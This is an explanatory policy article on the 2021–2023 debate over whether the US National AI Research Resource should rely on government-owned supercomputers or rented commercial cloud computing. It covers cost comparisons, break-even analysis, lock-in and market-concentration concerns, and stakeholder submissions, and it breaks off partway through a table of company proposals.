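# Build or rent: the debate over public and commercial computing for the US National AI Research Resource, 2021–2023

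## What the Task Force had to decide, and what "government-owned" could mean

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US plan for a shared national pool of computing, data, software and training, open to academics and students who do AI research. The NAIRR Task Force, a federal advisory committee of 12 members, worked out how to create it between June 2021 and January 2023. Among other things, the committee had to recommend whether the computing should come from publicly funded machines, time rented on machines owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or some mixture.

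By 2020, AI research needed computing that few universities could afford. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cites published estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. The Task Force found that access to computing on this scale had become concentrated in large companies, well-funded universities and the national laboratories, and that this was helping to draw leading researchers out of academia. Meanwhile, the number of undergraduates earning computer science degrees more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, to about 28,000.

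Congress responded with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, to set up a task force with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force was to have four members each from government, universities and private organisations. Congress required its plan to contain nine items, including "a plan for ownership and administration".

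In the same section, now part of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, Congress defined ownership as "responsibility and accountability for the implementation, deployment, and ongoing development" of the resource, along with staff support for that work. The definition does not mention legal title to hardware, so the Task Force could meet its legal duty by naming an agency to take charge, without saying who would own the servers. Congress did expect companies to play some part, since it also asked for a plan to sustain the resource through federal money and "partnerships with the private sector".

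The work ran as follows:

- **June 10, 2021.** The White House and NSF launched the Task Force, which first met in July.
- **July 23 to October 1, 2021.** The Task Force took a first round of public comments and received 84 responses. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle all wrote in, as did several national laboratories.
- **May 2022.** It published an interim report and opened a second round of comments, which closed on June 30. The final report lists 24 respondents to this round. IBM is on the list, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not.
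- **January 2023.** After 11 public meetings it approved and published the final report. Its role was advisory, and it had no power to build anything.

### What there was to build or rent

Training an AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that can do thousands of these small calculations at once. One server with four GPUs can train a modest model. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs working on the same job, and because they constantly exchange results, the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. A supercomputer is a large set of servers connected by very fast links. Its users submit jobs and wait in a queue.

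In commercial cloud computing, a company owns the data centre and rents out pieces of it over the internet, often by the hour or less. The customer gets a machine within minutes and pays for it only while it is switched on. The word "cloud" describes how people get access to a computer and implies little about the computer's design or owner. A company can rent out a cluster built much like a supercomputer, and a government agency can run its own cloud.

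### Four arrangements behind two words

The choice between government-owned and commercial computing covered at least four options, which differed in who held title to the machine, who operated it, who paid when it stood idle, and who could leave the arrangement and at what cost. Idle time is easy to overlook, but a supercomputer costs nearly as much when it is lightly used as when it is busy, and someone has already paid for the unused hours.

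| Arrangement, with a case | Title | Operator | Idle hours | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal machine at a national laboratory (Summit) | Generally the US government | The contractor that runs the laboratory | Department of Energy | The department can retire the machine, but has already paid for it |
| Grant-funded machine on a campus (Stampede2) | Ordinarily the university | The university | NSF, plus the university for costs outside the grant | NSF can stop when the award ends; the university keeps an ageing machine |
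| Capacity reserved from a company (the weather service's supercomputers) | The company | The company | The agency | The agency can go when the contract ends, if it has a replacement ready |
| Credits for the commercial cloud (CloudBank) | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | The researcher can stop any day, but has to move data and adapt software |

The supercomputer Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was about as government-owned as a research computer could be, but a contractor ran it rather than civil servants. The contractor, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, manages Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy.

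The word "public" is most misleading when applied to university supercomputers. NSF paid for Stampede2, a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin. But under the general federal rules for grants, a university that buys equipment with grant money ordinarily takes title to it, subject to conditions on its use. Stampede2 was therefore publicly funded but not federally owned. Anyone who cites such a machine as the model for a publicly owned NAIRR is arguing for universities to own the hardware and the federal government to pay for it. That may well be a good idea, but it gives the government less control over the hardware after the grant ends than federal ownership would.

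Researchers elsewhere did not have to arrange time on Stampede2 with Texas directly. An NSF programme called XSEDE (the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment) handled requests for Stampede2 and similar campus machines from 2011 until September 2022, when its successor, ACCESS, took over. Both programmes coordinate access to machines that belong to others. A researcher applies for an allocation of computing time and uses it free of charge. ACCESS is open to researchers "with or without supporting grants" (Dillon, 2025, *UC San Diego Leads $20M Grant to Provide Commercial Cloud Resources*). In January 2026, ACCESS announced that the same application process now also covers commercial clouds (ACCESS, 2026), so researchers can apply without needing to know who owns the computer they will use.

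Reserved commercial capacity is rented but works in many ways like something owned. The NAIRR Task Force counted "dedicated computing time or storage purchased from commercial cloud providers" among the resources that agencies might fund. The closest familiar example is in weather forecasting. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, makes its forecasts on a pair of supercomputers in Virginia and Arizona that a contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, supplies and runs. General Dynamics is not a cloud company like Amazon, but the division of duties is the same. The agency has sole use of the capacity and pays for it around the clock. This can be much like ownership with maintenance included if the agency keeps the machines busy, but otherwise it is paying for idle time on machines it will never own.

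With credits, the company bears the cost of hours when no one is renting its machines, and presumably covers it in its prices. But a researcher who forgets to switch off a rented machine is still charged for the time.

### CloudBank and STRIDES

When the Task Force began work, federal agencies already had two sizeable schemes for buying cloud time, and the schemes worked quite differently.

CloudBank belongs to NSF, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley. CloudBank's founding head, Michael Norman, sat on the Task Force. *Managed Services to Simplify Cloud Access for Computer Science Research and Education*, by Norman, Smallen and colleagues, lists the complaints CloudBank was meant to address: opaque bills, a different set-up procedure for every company, and students who overspend. Researchers applying to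 certain NSF grant competitions request cloud time in a separate document, outside the formal budget, but the two amounts together must stay under the competition's limit. If NSF makes the award, the research money goes to the university as usual and the cloud money goes to CloudBank, which opens the accounts, tracks the spending and pays the companies.

Keeping the cloud money away from the university avoids indirect costs, the percentage that universities add for overheads to much of what their researchers spend from a grant. At a rate of 50%, $20,000 of cloud time would use up $30,000 of the grant. Equipment purchases are usually exempt, so a professor could find it cheaper to buy a server than to rent one purely because of the overhead charge. Norman and colleagues explained that CloudBank removed this distortion for its users by treating cloud time like equipment, but only in competitions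 that NSF had opted in. They listed six such competitions.

The scheme has since grown. According to Dillon, NSF gave a second version $20 million in 2025 to support about 500 projects a year for five years. The awards are in dollars and, according to ACCESS's *CloudBank* page, can be spent across Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, with automatic alerts as the money runs down. The grant averages about $8,000 per project per year, before CloudBank pays its own staff. That is useful for a class or a modest experiment, but far short of what a million-dollar training run requires.

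STRIDES (the Science and Technology Research Infrastructure for Discovery, Experimentation, and Sustainability Initiative) is a buying arrangement run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH stresses in *About STRIDES* that "there is no 'STRIDES cloud'". It agreed terms with Google in July 2018, Amazon in September 2018 and Microsoft in July 2021. A laboratory with a current NIH award opens an account, or transfers an existing one, and gets a discount. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *NIH STRIDES Program Offerings* page, for example, describes the Google discounts as reductions from the company's ordinary commercial rates. Resellers handle the Amazon and Google accounts.

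CloudBank gives a researcher money to spend, while STRIDES discounts what the researcher buys with their own money. Under rules circulated in June 2020 (NIH 2020), a university could not carry over discounts it had already negotiated, and an Amazon customer had to buy through one reseller, Four Points Technology. NIH's *FAQs* list three options for Google users when a grant ends: win new funding, move the data to a repository that NIH pays for, or keep the project where it is and pay full price.

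### What the government had already recommended

In November 2020, seven months before the Task Force existed, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, published advice on renting commercial computing. *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020) followed from an executive order that President Trump signed in February 2019. The council advised agencies to run pilot projects with commercial clouds and share what they learned, train researchers to use the clouds, work out common ways of logging in, and promote open methods that let AI software run on any company's cloud without rewriting.

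The council's case for the cloud drew on a workshop that NSF had funded in 2018. Participants argued that renting is much faster than buying and installing machines, and that renters get new hardware as the companies introduce it. Both points are plausible, but neither is about price. Because the order was about making better use of the cloud, the council did not compare renting with building, and its advice is not evidence that renting is better. It wanted an evaluation of the pilots, including what they saved on local machines. It also raised the overhead problem and noted that existing law kept some agencies from changing the rates.

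The council expected the pilots to show whether a "National Research Cloud" was feasible. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had proposed one earlier in 2020, and a Stanford white paper discussed its costs the following year. Lynne Parker and Erwin Gianchandani, two of the officials who helped write the council's advice, later became the Task Force's first co-chairs.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence* (2022) came out in July 2022, after the Task Force's interim report. In it, a subcommittee found that agencies had obtained specialised AI hardware faster through the cloud than they could have by buying it. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, had run large training experiments on advanced GPUs that were very hard to buy. But costs varied from project to project, researchers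 accidentally used up their credits by choosing a wrong setting, and officials were unsure which category of appropriated money could pay for which kind of computing. The subcommittee thought agencies still needed, among other things, a guide to when to use a commercial cloud and when to use a machine of their own.

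## Whether owning costs less than renting

The main argument for publicly owned computing was that it would be cheaper. A cloud company's prices have to cover its idle hours and a profit, while a public owner needs no profit and has few idle hours if it keeps the machine busy. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Researchers would use the machine nearly all the time.
2. Cloud companies would not offer discounts large enough to close the gap.
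3. The comparison counts staff, electricity and buildings as well as hardware.
4. The hardware stays useful long enough to repay its purchase price.

### The break-even rule

Let F be the annual cost of an owned machine, which hardly changes with use: the purchase price divided by the years of service, plus a year's staff, power, maintenance and space. Call the number of node-hours the machine can offer in a year H, where a node-hour is one server for one hour. If researchers use a fraction u of those hours, each hour they use costs F/(uH). If a cloud company charges p for an hour on an equivalent server, owning is cheaper when:

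u > F/(pH)

Suppose a university has 20 GPU servers that cost it $700,000 a year in total. They provide 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 node-hours a year, so an hour costs about $4 if the servers are never idle. If a similar cloud server rents for $10 an hour, owning costs less than renting when utilisation is above 40%. The university pays about $5 for each hour of use at 80% utilisation and about $20 at 20%.

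A discount lowers p and makes owning harder to justify. If the cloud company took 40% off, the university would need to keep its servers busy 67% of the time. Forgotten costs and a shorter working life have the same effect because they raise F. Amazon charges much less if a customer commits to paying for one or three years whether or not it uses the server, so a customer with irregular needs usually pays a higher p.

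### The campus studies

*Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford white paper by Ho, King and colleagues published in October 2021, drew on four comparisons from universities and research computing centres. Preston Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Purdue University's shared clusters, and Rajamohan and Settlage (2020) studied Virginia Tech's. *Return on Investment for three cyberinfrastructure facilities* (Stewart, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) examined Indiana University's supercomputer Big Red II. Compute Canada, a national partnership of academic computing centres, assessed its own machines in 2016.

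| Machines | Owning | Renting | Discount that closes the gap | What the cost of owning covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 1 | 2.73 (Amazon), 3.24 (Microsoft), 5.54 (Google) | 63%, 69%, 82% | Hardware and power, but not staff |
| Indiana | $10.1 million | $24.9 million (Amazon) | 59% | Hardware, maintenance, administrators, power, space |
| Virginia Tech | $15.5 million | $136.3 million (Amazon) | 89% | Hardware, software services, administration, power, facilities |
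| Compute Canada | 1 | 4 to 10 | 75% to 90% | "Owning and operating" the clusters |

If renting costs r times as much as owning, a cloud company has to cut its price by a fraction 1 − 1/r to match the cost of owning. For Indiana and Virginia Tech, the researchers already used Amazon's lower prices for customers who commit in advance, so this cut would come on top of that discount.

The Purdue and Virginia Tech figures cover five years on both sides. The Indiana figures compare the same core-hours (one processor core for one hour) on both sides, although the white paper sets the university's total investment against a "three-year reservation" with Amazon. The three years refer only to the price plan. Stewart and colleagues took the 638 million core-hours that Big Red II delivered from mid-2013 to the end of 2017 and priced them at Amazon's February 2018 rates. This is the most convincing design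 of the four because it starts from hours people actually used, so Indiana's side includes the cost of all its idle time. On these figures, the machine paid for itself after one to two years of normal use. The comparison leaves out Big Red II's 676 GPUs, which would have added about $10 million to the Amazon bill.

The Purdue comparison is weaker on costs. Smith and colleagues left out staff costs because, they argued, a university needs staff either way. That is true of people who help researchers with software, but less true of people who replace failed parts. Electricity is also easy to miss when a university pays the bill centrally. EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine for university technology staff, reported in 2015 that power and cooling for one rack of research computers could cost up to $50,000 a year. The rack of servers in its example cost about $100,000 to buy.

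Stewart and colleagues also priced Jetstream, a cloud that NSF paid for and universities ran. It cost NSF about $2.6 million a year, including user support, while the same usage on Amazon's cloud would have cost $5.1 million to $8.0 million. The gap is smaller than in most of the campus studies, but Jetstream is a closer model for a public NAIRR than a campus machine is.

Compute Canada and the researchers at Indiana and Purdue had some stake in the answer, because their organisations run such machines. Still, only very large errors could reverse gaps of this size. Chalker, Hillegas and colleagues (2020) found in a survey that universities had generally judged cloud supercomputing too expensive, although most respondents also came from academic computing.

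### Stanford's own estimate

Ho and colleagues also made an estimate for Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer much closer to what AI researchers need. They calculated what it would cost to rent the same number of the same GPUs from Amazon for five years. Summit has 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs, equivalent to 3,456 of Amazon's eight-GPU servers.

They put Summit's cost at about $192 million, made up of as much as $155 million for construction, $15 million for one-off engineering, about $15 million for maintenance, and interest. For Amazon, they took the lowest public rate, which requires a three-year commitment, extended it to five years and subtracted 10%, a discount that one major university had negotiated. With every server in constant use, Amazon would cost about $1.4 billion, or 7.5 times as much as Summit. Amazon would have to cut its standard rates by 88% to compete.

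Summit costs $38.4 million a year and provides the equivalent of 30.3 million hours on an Amazon server. That works out to $1.27 an hour, compared with roughly $9.50 from Amazon, so by the break-even rule owning would be cheaper at any utilisation above 13%.

But this F is much too small. Ho and colleagues could not find good figures for electricity and cooling, and they acknowledged that they might have missed other running costs. The white paper also reports that Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million to run all its systems in 2021, including power, space, leases and staff. Charging all of that to Summit for five years would raise its cost to about $1.3 billion and nearly eliminate the gap. This would overstate Summit's cost, since the budget also covered other machines and some of the user support that cloud customers need too. But charging even half of it would reduce the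 ratio from 7.5 to 1.9, and Summit would have to be busy more than half the time to be cheaper. Owning probably still costs less, but the 7.5 ratio is not a sound basis for a budget.

They also tested light use, with the servers running 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, which is a quarter of the available time. Amazon still cost 2.8 times as much. They based this pattern on research suggesting that GPUs sit idle 30% of the time in AI training. But that research measured how busy the chips are while a job is running, and a cloud customer still pays for the server when they pause during a job. The break-even rule depends on how long a server has no job to run.

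Some evidence suggests that shared academic machines are rarely short of jobs. Compute Canada estimated that it had met only about 55% of the demand for ordinary processor time in 2018. Queues also even out peaks in demand. Waiting delays researchers' work, but none of these comparisons includes that delay.

### The case for renting

The best reason to rent is speed. Ho and colleagues expected a new supercomputer to take about two years to build, plus the time needed to invite and judge bids, and they warned of delays and overspending. A credit programme could begin soon after officials had settled the rules. A doctoral student with two years of funding left could use those credits, but not a cheaper machine that arrived in three years.

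Renting also suits demand that is hard to predict. If fewer researchers than expected applied to the NAIRR, the government could buy fewer credits, but it could not shrink a supercomputer it had already bought. If many researchers needed servers in the same month, a cloud company might have some to spare. Stewart and colleagues repeat a common estimate that commercial clouds run at 50% utilisation or less, while Jetstream aimed for about 75%. Part of the higher price of renting therefore pays for spare machines, which are good value for a laboratory with occasional large jobs but not for a national pool with a permanent queue.

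Cloud customers also have a wider choice of hardware. A researcher can test a program on a small server and then rent a large one for the final run. Some cloud companies design AI chips that nobody else offers. Amazon introduced new types of GPU server in 2016, 2017 and 2020, and the last two roughly coincided with the release of new Nvidia chips. The Department of Energy, by contrast, has typically kept a supercomputer for about seven years.

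Finally, many AI researchers already knew the commercial clouds and their software. Ho and colleagues thought no one had yet shown that a public system could be as easy to use at this scale. EdTech Magazine (2023) described one university where, before research computing moved to the cloud, most of the faculty preferred Windows but the campus machines ran Linux, and technicians had to walk to another building to fix them. But Jetstream suggests that a publicly owned system can be easy to use. Its designers offered a menu of ready-made set-ups, and more than 80% of its users had never run a queued job on any other machine in NSF's national network.

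Even researchers who favour ownership accept part of this case. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, see a role for commercial clouds for unusual equipment needs, regulated data such as health records, and sudden peaks in demand. They add that a very small institution may be right to rent everything it cannot run on desktop computers, because it cannot hire and keep the staff to run its own machines.

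### Credits first, with a public pilot

Ho and colleagues recommended both renting and building. The NAIRR would begin by expanding cloud credits along the lines of CloudBank and negotiating prices with cloud companies. At the same time, the government would pay for a pilot of publicly owned computing, built by a contractor or grant recipient and run much like a national laboratory or a university supercomputing centre.

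They reasoned that building looked cheaper in the long run, but that only credits could help researchers within the first two years. They also did not know whether a public system could match the commercial software, or what its full running cost would be. A pilot could resolve both uncertainties before the government committed to a machine on the scale of Summit. The results would guide the long-term choice, although Ho and colleagues expected even a public system to need a way to handle sudden peaks in demand.

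This seems right given what they knew in 2021. The weak point is the assumption that cloud providers would have enough GPUs to rent. Ho and colleagues did warn of shortages, and said the companies might have to build much new capacity for a programme of this size.

### Later tests of the argument

In 2023, Oak Ridge tested the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds on the kind of work it normally runs on its own supercomputers. Lange, Papatheodore and colleagues (2023) reported on the trial in *Evaluating the Cloud for Capability Class Leadership Workloads*. According to The Next Platform's *Sky-High Hurdles, Clouded Judgements for IaaS at Exascale*, a cloud server cost about $40 an hour, compared with an estimated $2.35 for Frontier, Summit's successor.

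That 17-fold gap exaggerates the advantage of owning. The $40 is a public price, which a large customer with a long contract would not pay, and the servers contain different chips. But the $2.35 seems to include more than hardware. Frontier has roughly 9,400 servers, so the rate comes to about $190 million a year, nearly twice the $100 million a year that its $500 million price comes to over five years.

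The trial did more to undermine the idea that cloud capacity follows demand. When a job needed more servers than were free, cloud providers often supplied some and charged for them while the job waited for the rest. The Oak Ridge team spent nearly $50,000 on these idle servers. Amazon limited the team to 32 servers with Nvidia's A100 chip, and Google could not provide the A100 servers the team wanted, so the team used older V100s there. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the cloud services for such work as "still nascent", though it noted significant progress. An earlier Department of Energy study, begun in 2009 and reported on by Berkeley Lab, similarly found cloud computing useful but no replacement for the national supercomputing centres.

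*Financial Case Study on the Use of Cloud Resources in HEP Computing*, published in 2024 by Misawa, Hollowell and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory, gives a better price comparison for AI hardware. It compares the laboratory's own cluster of A100 GPUs with the nearest Amazon equivalent over five years. Renting cost about four times as much at the rate for a three-year commitment, and more than 2.5 times as much at "spot" prices, which apply to spare servers that Amazon can take back at short notice. These ratios assume that the cluster is always busy. By the break-even rule, owning would still be cheaper down to about 25% utilisation against the first price and 40% against the second. The first premise is therefore stronger than necessary, since a machine that is busy half the time could still be worth owning.

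Brookhaven's figures include power and cooling but leave out the building, which the laboratory already had, and the labour of maintaining the computing hardware, which Misawa and colleagues considered small. A NAIRR machine could benefit from the same savings only in an existing centre. Misawa and colleagues found an exception to the general result in the storage of users' personal files, which cost less than half as much at Amazon, mainly because Amazon could move files that nobody was opening onto cheaper disks. The large working files that research programs read and write cost more than six times as much to store at Amazon.

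The full cost of ownership remains the least certain part of the argument. Snapp-Childs and colleagues argue that Indiana's 2018 conclusion still holds for the work that universities usually run on clusters, but they rely on the earlier study instead of pricing a new machine. They add that renting has hidden costs too, because if a university cuts its computing staff when it moves to the cloud, its scientists may do the same work less efficiently.

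Discounts had grown by 2025, but probably not enough to make renting cheaper than owning. Sochat and Milroy (2025), in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, report that an Amazon server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost $55.04 to $92.46 an hour on demand, and $31.46 if the customer booked a block of time in advance, a saving of 43% to 66%. At $31.46 an hour and 70% utilisation, owning is cheaper if the server's total cost over five years, including staff and power, is less than about $965,000. Such servers sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, which leaves plenty of room for running costs. However, smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs often charge less than Amazon, and none of the studies here included them.

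Commercial clouds cannot always supply new hardware on request. Sochat, Milroy and colleagues (2025), in *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications*, wanted 256 recent GPUs for a trial at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They could not get that many recent ones on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and had to use V100s, which were three generations old. They also mention a trial that ran up $4,000 in charges while waiting for servers that never arrived. Renting may still be the quickest way to get a few GPUs, but a researcher who needs hundreds at once may have to book ahead or wait, much as on a supercomputer.

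The premise about useful life has weakened, at least for the largest AI models. Livermore's trial shows that V100s were still useful in 2025, and Amazon's listed price for eight of them was $34.33 an hour. But a customer who booked ahead could get eight H100s, which are several times faster, for less. An agency that had bought V100s in 2018 could keep running them cheaply, but researchers training large models would have wanted something newer well before the usual seven years were up. A shorter life raises F, though not necessarily enough to make renting cheaper. If Brookhaven had to replace its A100s after two and a half years instead of five, its annual cost would at most double, and renting at Amazon's three-year rate would still cost about twice as much.

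## Lock-in, market concentration and who stood to gain

Some critics would have objected to renting from the large cloud companies even at a low price. They had three separate worries, which people in the debate often treated as one. The first was lock-in, where the government might come to depend on one company and find it too costly to leave. The second was market concentration, because public money might strengthen firms that already dominated. The third was influence over research, since whoever supplied the computing might affect which questions scientists studied. A contract that the government could easily leave would address only the first worry.

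Many of the arguments appear in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), which collects the responses to the first round of comments. (OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

### Lock-in

The lock-in argument depends on data being expensive to move, researchers' programs coming to rely on tools only one company offers, and people trained on one system being slow on another. It also depends on the buyer one day wanting to leave, which is likely in a national programme meant to last for decades, since prices and chips will change well within that time.

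Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free and charge them to take it out. At Amazon's 2021 list prices, which began at 9 cents a gigabyte and fell with volume, taking out 100 terabytes cost roughly $8,000. That is a lot for one researcher, about as much as CloudBank now has for an average project in a year. A national agency could afford the fee or negotiate a waiver. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft began to waive it for customers leaving altogether.

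IBM warned OSTP and NSF about "data gravity", the tendency of programs and users to gather wherever a large collection of data is stored. If the NAIRR kept its government data on one company's cloud, researchers would have a strong reason to compute there even if another company charged less. IBM therefore wanted the NAIRR to require that its data could be copied and moved. Researchers who use Google through NIH's cloud scheme already face a mild version of this problem when their grants run out.

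Lock-in from proprietary tools is harder to avoid. Google recommended containers, which package a program with the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any company's servers or on a university's own. This works well for a program that needs only a server. But Google also noted that many cloud AI services, such as those that tune a model's settings automatically, need closer ties to the AI software than a container usually provides. Amazon and Microsoft both promoted ready-made AI services to the Task Force. These can save researchers a lot of time, but a laboratory that builds its work around them may have to rewrite much of it to move elsewhere.

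The companies also offered training. Amazon listed free courses in using its own cloud, and Microsoft reported training more than 3,500 teachers at 450 colleges and universities around the world. Students need these skills, and much of what they learn on one cloud carries over to another. Microsoft itself thought universities should not redesign their degrees around particular products.

Maria Patterson, who responded as an individual, wanted to avoid lock-in by letting the NAIRR use commercial clouds for extra capacity when researchers ran out, but never for a core service that open-source software could not exactly replace. She thought anyone with suitable hardware should be able to repeat the research on their own machines. Oracle proposed a layer of software that hides the differences between clouds, so that a program written once runs on all of them. But such a layer may also hide the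 special chips and features that were part of the case for renting.

The government could also put its contracts out to bid again every few years. This would keep prices down if at least two companies could do the work and researchers could move between them. If only one company won each time, every user would have to move whenever the winner changed, so the government would probably do better to contract with several companies at once, as CloudBank does. That would protect the programme more than it would protect a researcher with years of data and code on one cloud.

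Researchers who use publicly owned computers also have to move sometimes. When the Department of Energy retires a supercomputer, its users have to adapt their programs to another one, but the department has no reason to make the move difficult.

### The letter from AI Now and Data & Society

The most thorough attack on the NAIRR came from AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology. Amba Kak, Brittany Smith, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker signed their joint letter to the Task Force, dated October 1, 2021. They argued as follows:

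1. AI research of the kind the NAIRR would support needs huge amounts of computing and data, which a few companies control.
2. In the short to medium term, no institution "meaningfully separate from the large tech platform companies" could provide computing on that scale.
3. The government would therefore have to license it from those same companies.
4. This would make the companies more powerful and harder to regulate, although the NAIRR's stated purpose was to "democratize" AI research.

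The critics were in effect accusing the government of planning to subsidise the firms whose power it said it wanted to check. They pointed out that advocates of the NAIRR kept calling for "public-private partnerships", and quoted John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, also supported the plan. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

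It would be easy to read the letter as a case for publicly owned machines, but the institutes did not ask for any. They advised the Task Force to recommend against shared computing infrastructure altogether. They wanted the money to pay for:

- scholarships for underrepresented students and for research on how technology and society affect each other
- fellowships that would place scholars of this kind in federal agencies
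- public forums where the communities most harmed by AI could influence its design and use

The institutes also wanted NSF to stop letting companies co-fund NSF's own AI research institutes. Their other objections would apply to a government supercomputer too. They argued that large AI models could discriminate against marginalised groups and used a lot of energy, and that nobody had yet worked out how to share government data safely. They wanted the NAIRR to pause at least until the privacy problems were solved. They also objected to presenting AI research as a race against China, a framing they thought served technology companies and defence contractors.

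*Democratize AI?* (2021), a summary that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society published four days later, again described licensing from the large companies as the only plausible path in the near term. The debate thus included at least three positions: renting, building, and spending the money on something else.

The second step of the argument is too strong. Oak Ridge was already running Summit for the Department of Energy. Summit was busy with other science, so the NAIRR would have needed new machines, but the government clearly knew how to get them. The institutes were more persuasive when they argued that the companies' software tools define how people do AI research. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes supercomputers, similarly told OSTP and NSF that most work on the main AI frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, was happening outside the scientific community. Google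 created TensorFlow and Facebook created PyTorch, but both are free and open source, so the government could run them on a public machine without paying either company.

The direct effect on the cloud market would also have been small. Google suggested a NAIRR budget of at least $500 million a year. Even if Amazon had received all $500 million, that would have added less than 1% to its cloud revenue, which was roughly $62 billion in 2021. The indirect effects could matter more, because thousands of students would get used to a few companies' products and take those habits into their jobs. The institutes noted that opponents of antitrust action were already citing competition with China. This makes it reasonable to worry that buying cloud time would make the government more lenient in regulating the providers, but it is not evidence that such purchases have that effect.

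### Whether ownership cures concentration

Buying machines would move some of the money away from cloud companies, but much of it would go to another concentrated industry. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips in 2021, and much research software relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips. A university that owned its servers could therefore avoid depending on Amazon but still find it hard to switch from Nvidia. AMD offered some competition and supplied chips for Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer.

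HPE described three kinds of AI hardware. Some chips fit into standard servers through open connections, so several manufacturers can offer comparable machines. Others come inside sealed "appliances" that the customer cannot easily combine with other equipment. Cloud companies also have some chips of their own that they rent out but do not sell. HPE wanted the NAIRR to promote an open reference design for future systems. That would help HPE sell servers, but it would also give a public buyer more bidders to choose from.

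Renting offers a wider choice of chips, but using them can create a new dependence on a supplier. The NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, a group of physicists and AI researchers, asked for a mix of hardware that included TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which researchers mostly have to rent from Google. Using TPUs would make the NAIRR less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Google.

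Owning computers addresses lock-in better than it addresses market concentration. Once an agency has bought a machine, no supplier can withdraw it or raise the price of using it. But the agency will need new chips in a few years, and it will probably have to buy them from the same few companies.

### Influence over what researchers study

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also argued that the companies had already changed the direction of computer science. They said the AI boom of the 2010s came from newly available computing power and web data rather than scientific breakthroughs. They thought company money then drew universities towards problems that needed those resources, and researchers came to see such work as cutting-edge. Ho and colleagues gave more credit to better algorithms, but agreed that AI innovation depended too much on the private sector.

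This history is hard to test, since academics may also have turned to large models because they worked. Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton gave OSTP and NSF a more specific example. They wanted independent researchers to check companies' claims about AI, including claims that products can predict which job applicants will do well. But reproducing a company's results for a large language model could cost more than a university researcher could afford, and the company might not share its data. They recommended that the NAIRR support systematic reviews of research that uses machine learning and set up standard datasets for measuring progress, but took no side on who should own the computers.

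Their submission also weakens the case against shared computing. AI Now and Data & Society stressed that lawyers, historians and community groups can study many of AI's harms without a GPU. But checking a company's claims about a large model often requires one. If the government provides no computing, anyone who wants to do that work has to ask a company for it or give up the project.

Any large pool of free GPU time makes research that needs GPUs more attractive, whether the GPUs belong to Amazon or the Department of Energy. Ownership therefore matters less for this effect than for lock-in, which helps to explain why the two institutes did not ask for a public supercomputer.

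The people who allocate computing time also have influence over research. The NSF institute said that researchers with exploratory ideas could not write the applications that the national computing programmes required, because they did not know in advance what they would find. It also said that peer review of proposals favours established scientists, and suggested reserving a fixed share of the computing for junior researchers. Amazon proposed an advisory board that would include private-sector AI experts and help set the NAIRR's goals and allocate its resources. A seat on that board could give a company more say over research than a contract to supply servers would.

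### Whether doing nothing would be worse

Supporters of the NAIRR could reply that AI research was already becoming more concentrated without it. Ho and colleagues reported that in 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into industry as academia. Ten years later, two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. Ho and colleagues also cited an estimate that 82% of the algorithms in use today came from federally funded universities and non-profits, so a weaker academic sector could eventually harm industry too.

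This is a good argument for helping universities, whoever owns the computers. A student who can train a model at a university on rented servers has one less reason to leave for Google, even if Google owns the servers. But salaries also draw researchers into industry, and the figures do not show how many would have stayed for better computing.

This argument is a weaker reply to AI Now and Data & Society, because they wanted the government to spend the money on other kinds of research and on public oversight. To answer them, supporters would have to show that computing was a better use of the same money. Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan's point about checking companies' claims is probably the best start, though it would justify a much smaller programme than the one Google had in mind.

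### What the companies asked for

Cloud companies stood to gain from credits, and hardware makers from construction. Their proposals to OSTP and NSF mostly matched their products.

| Company | What it could sell | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing | NSF in charge, with cloud companies supplying computing; small trials first |
| Google | Cloud computing, including its own chips | Several commercial clouds on one platform, and no new government or university cloud |
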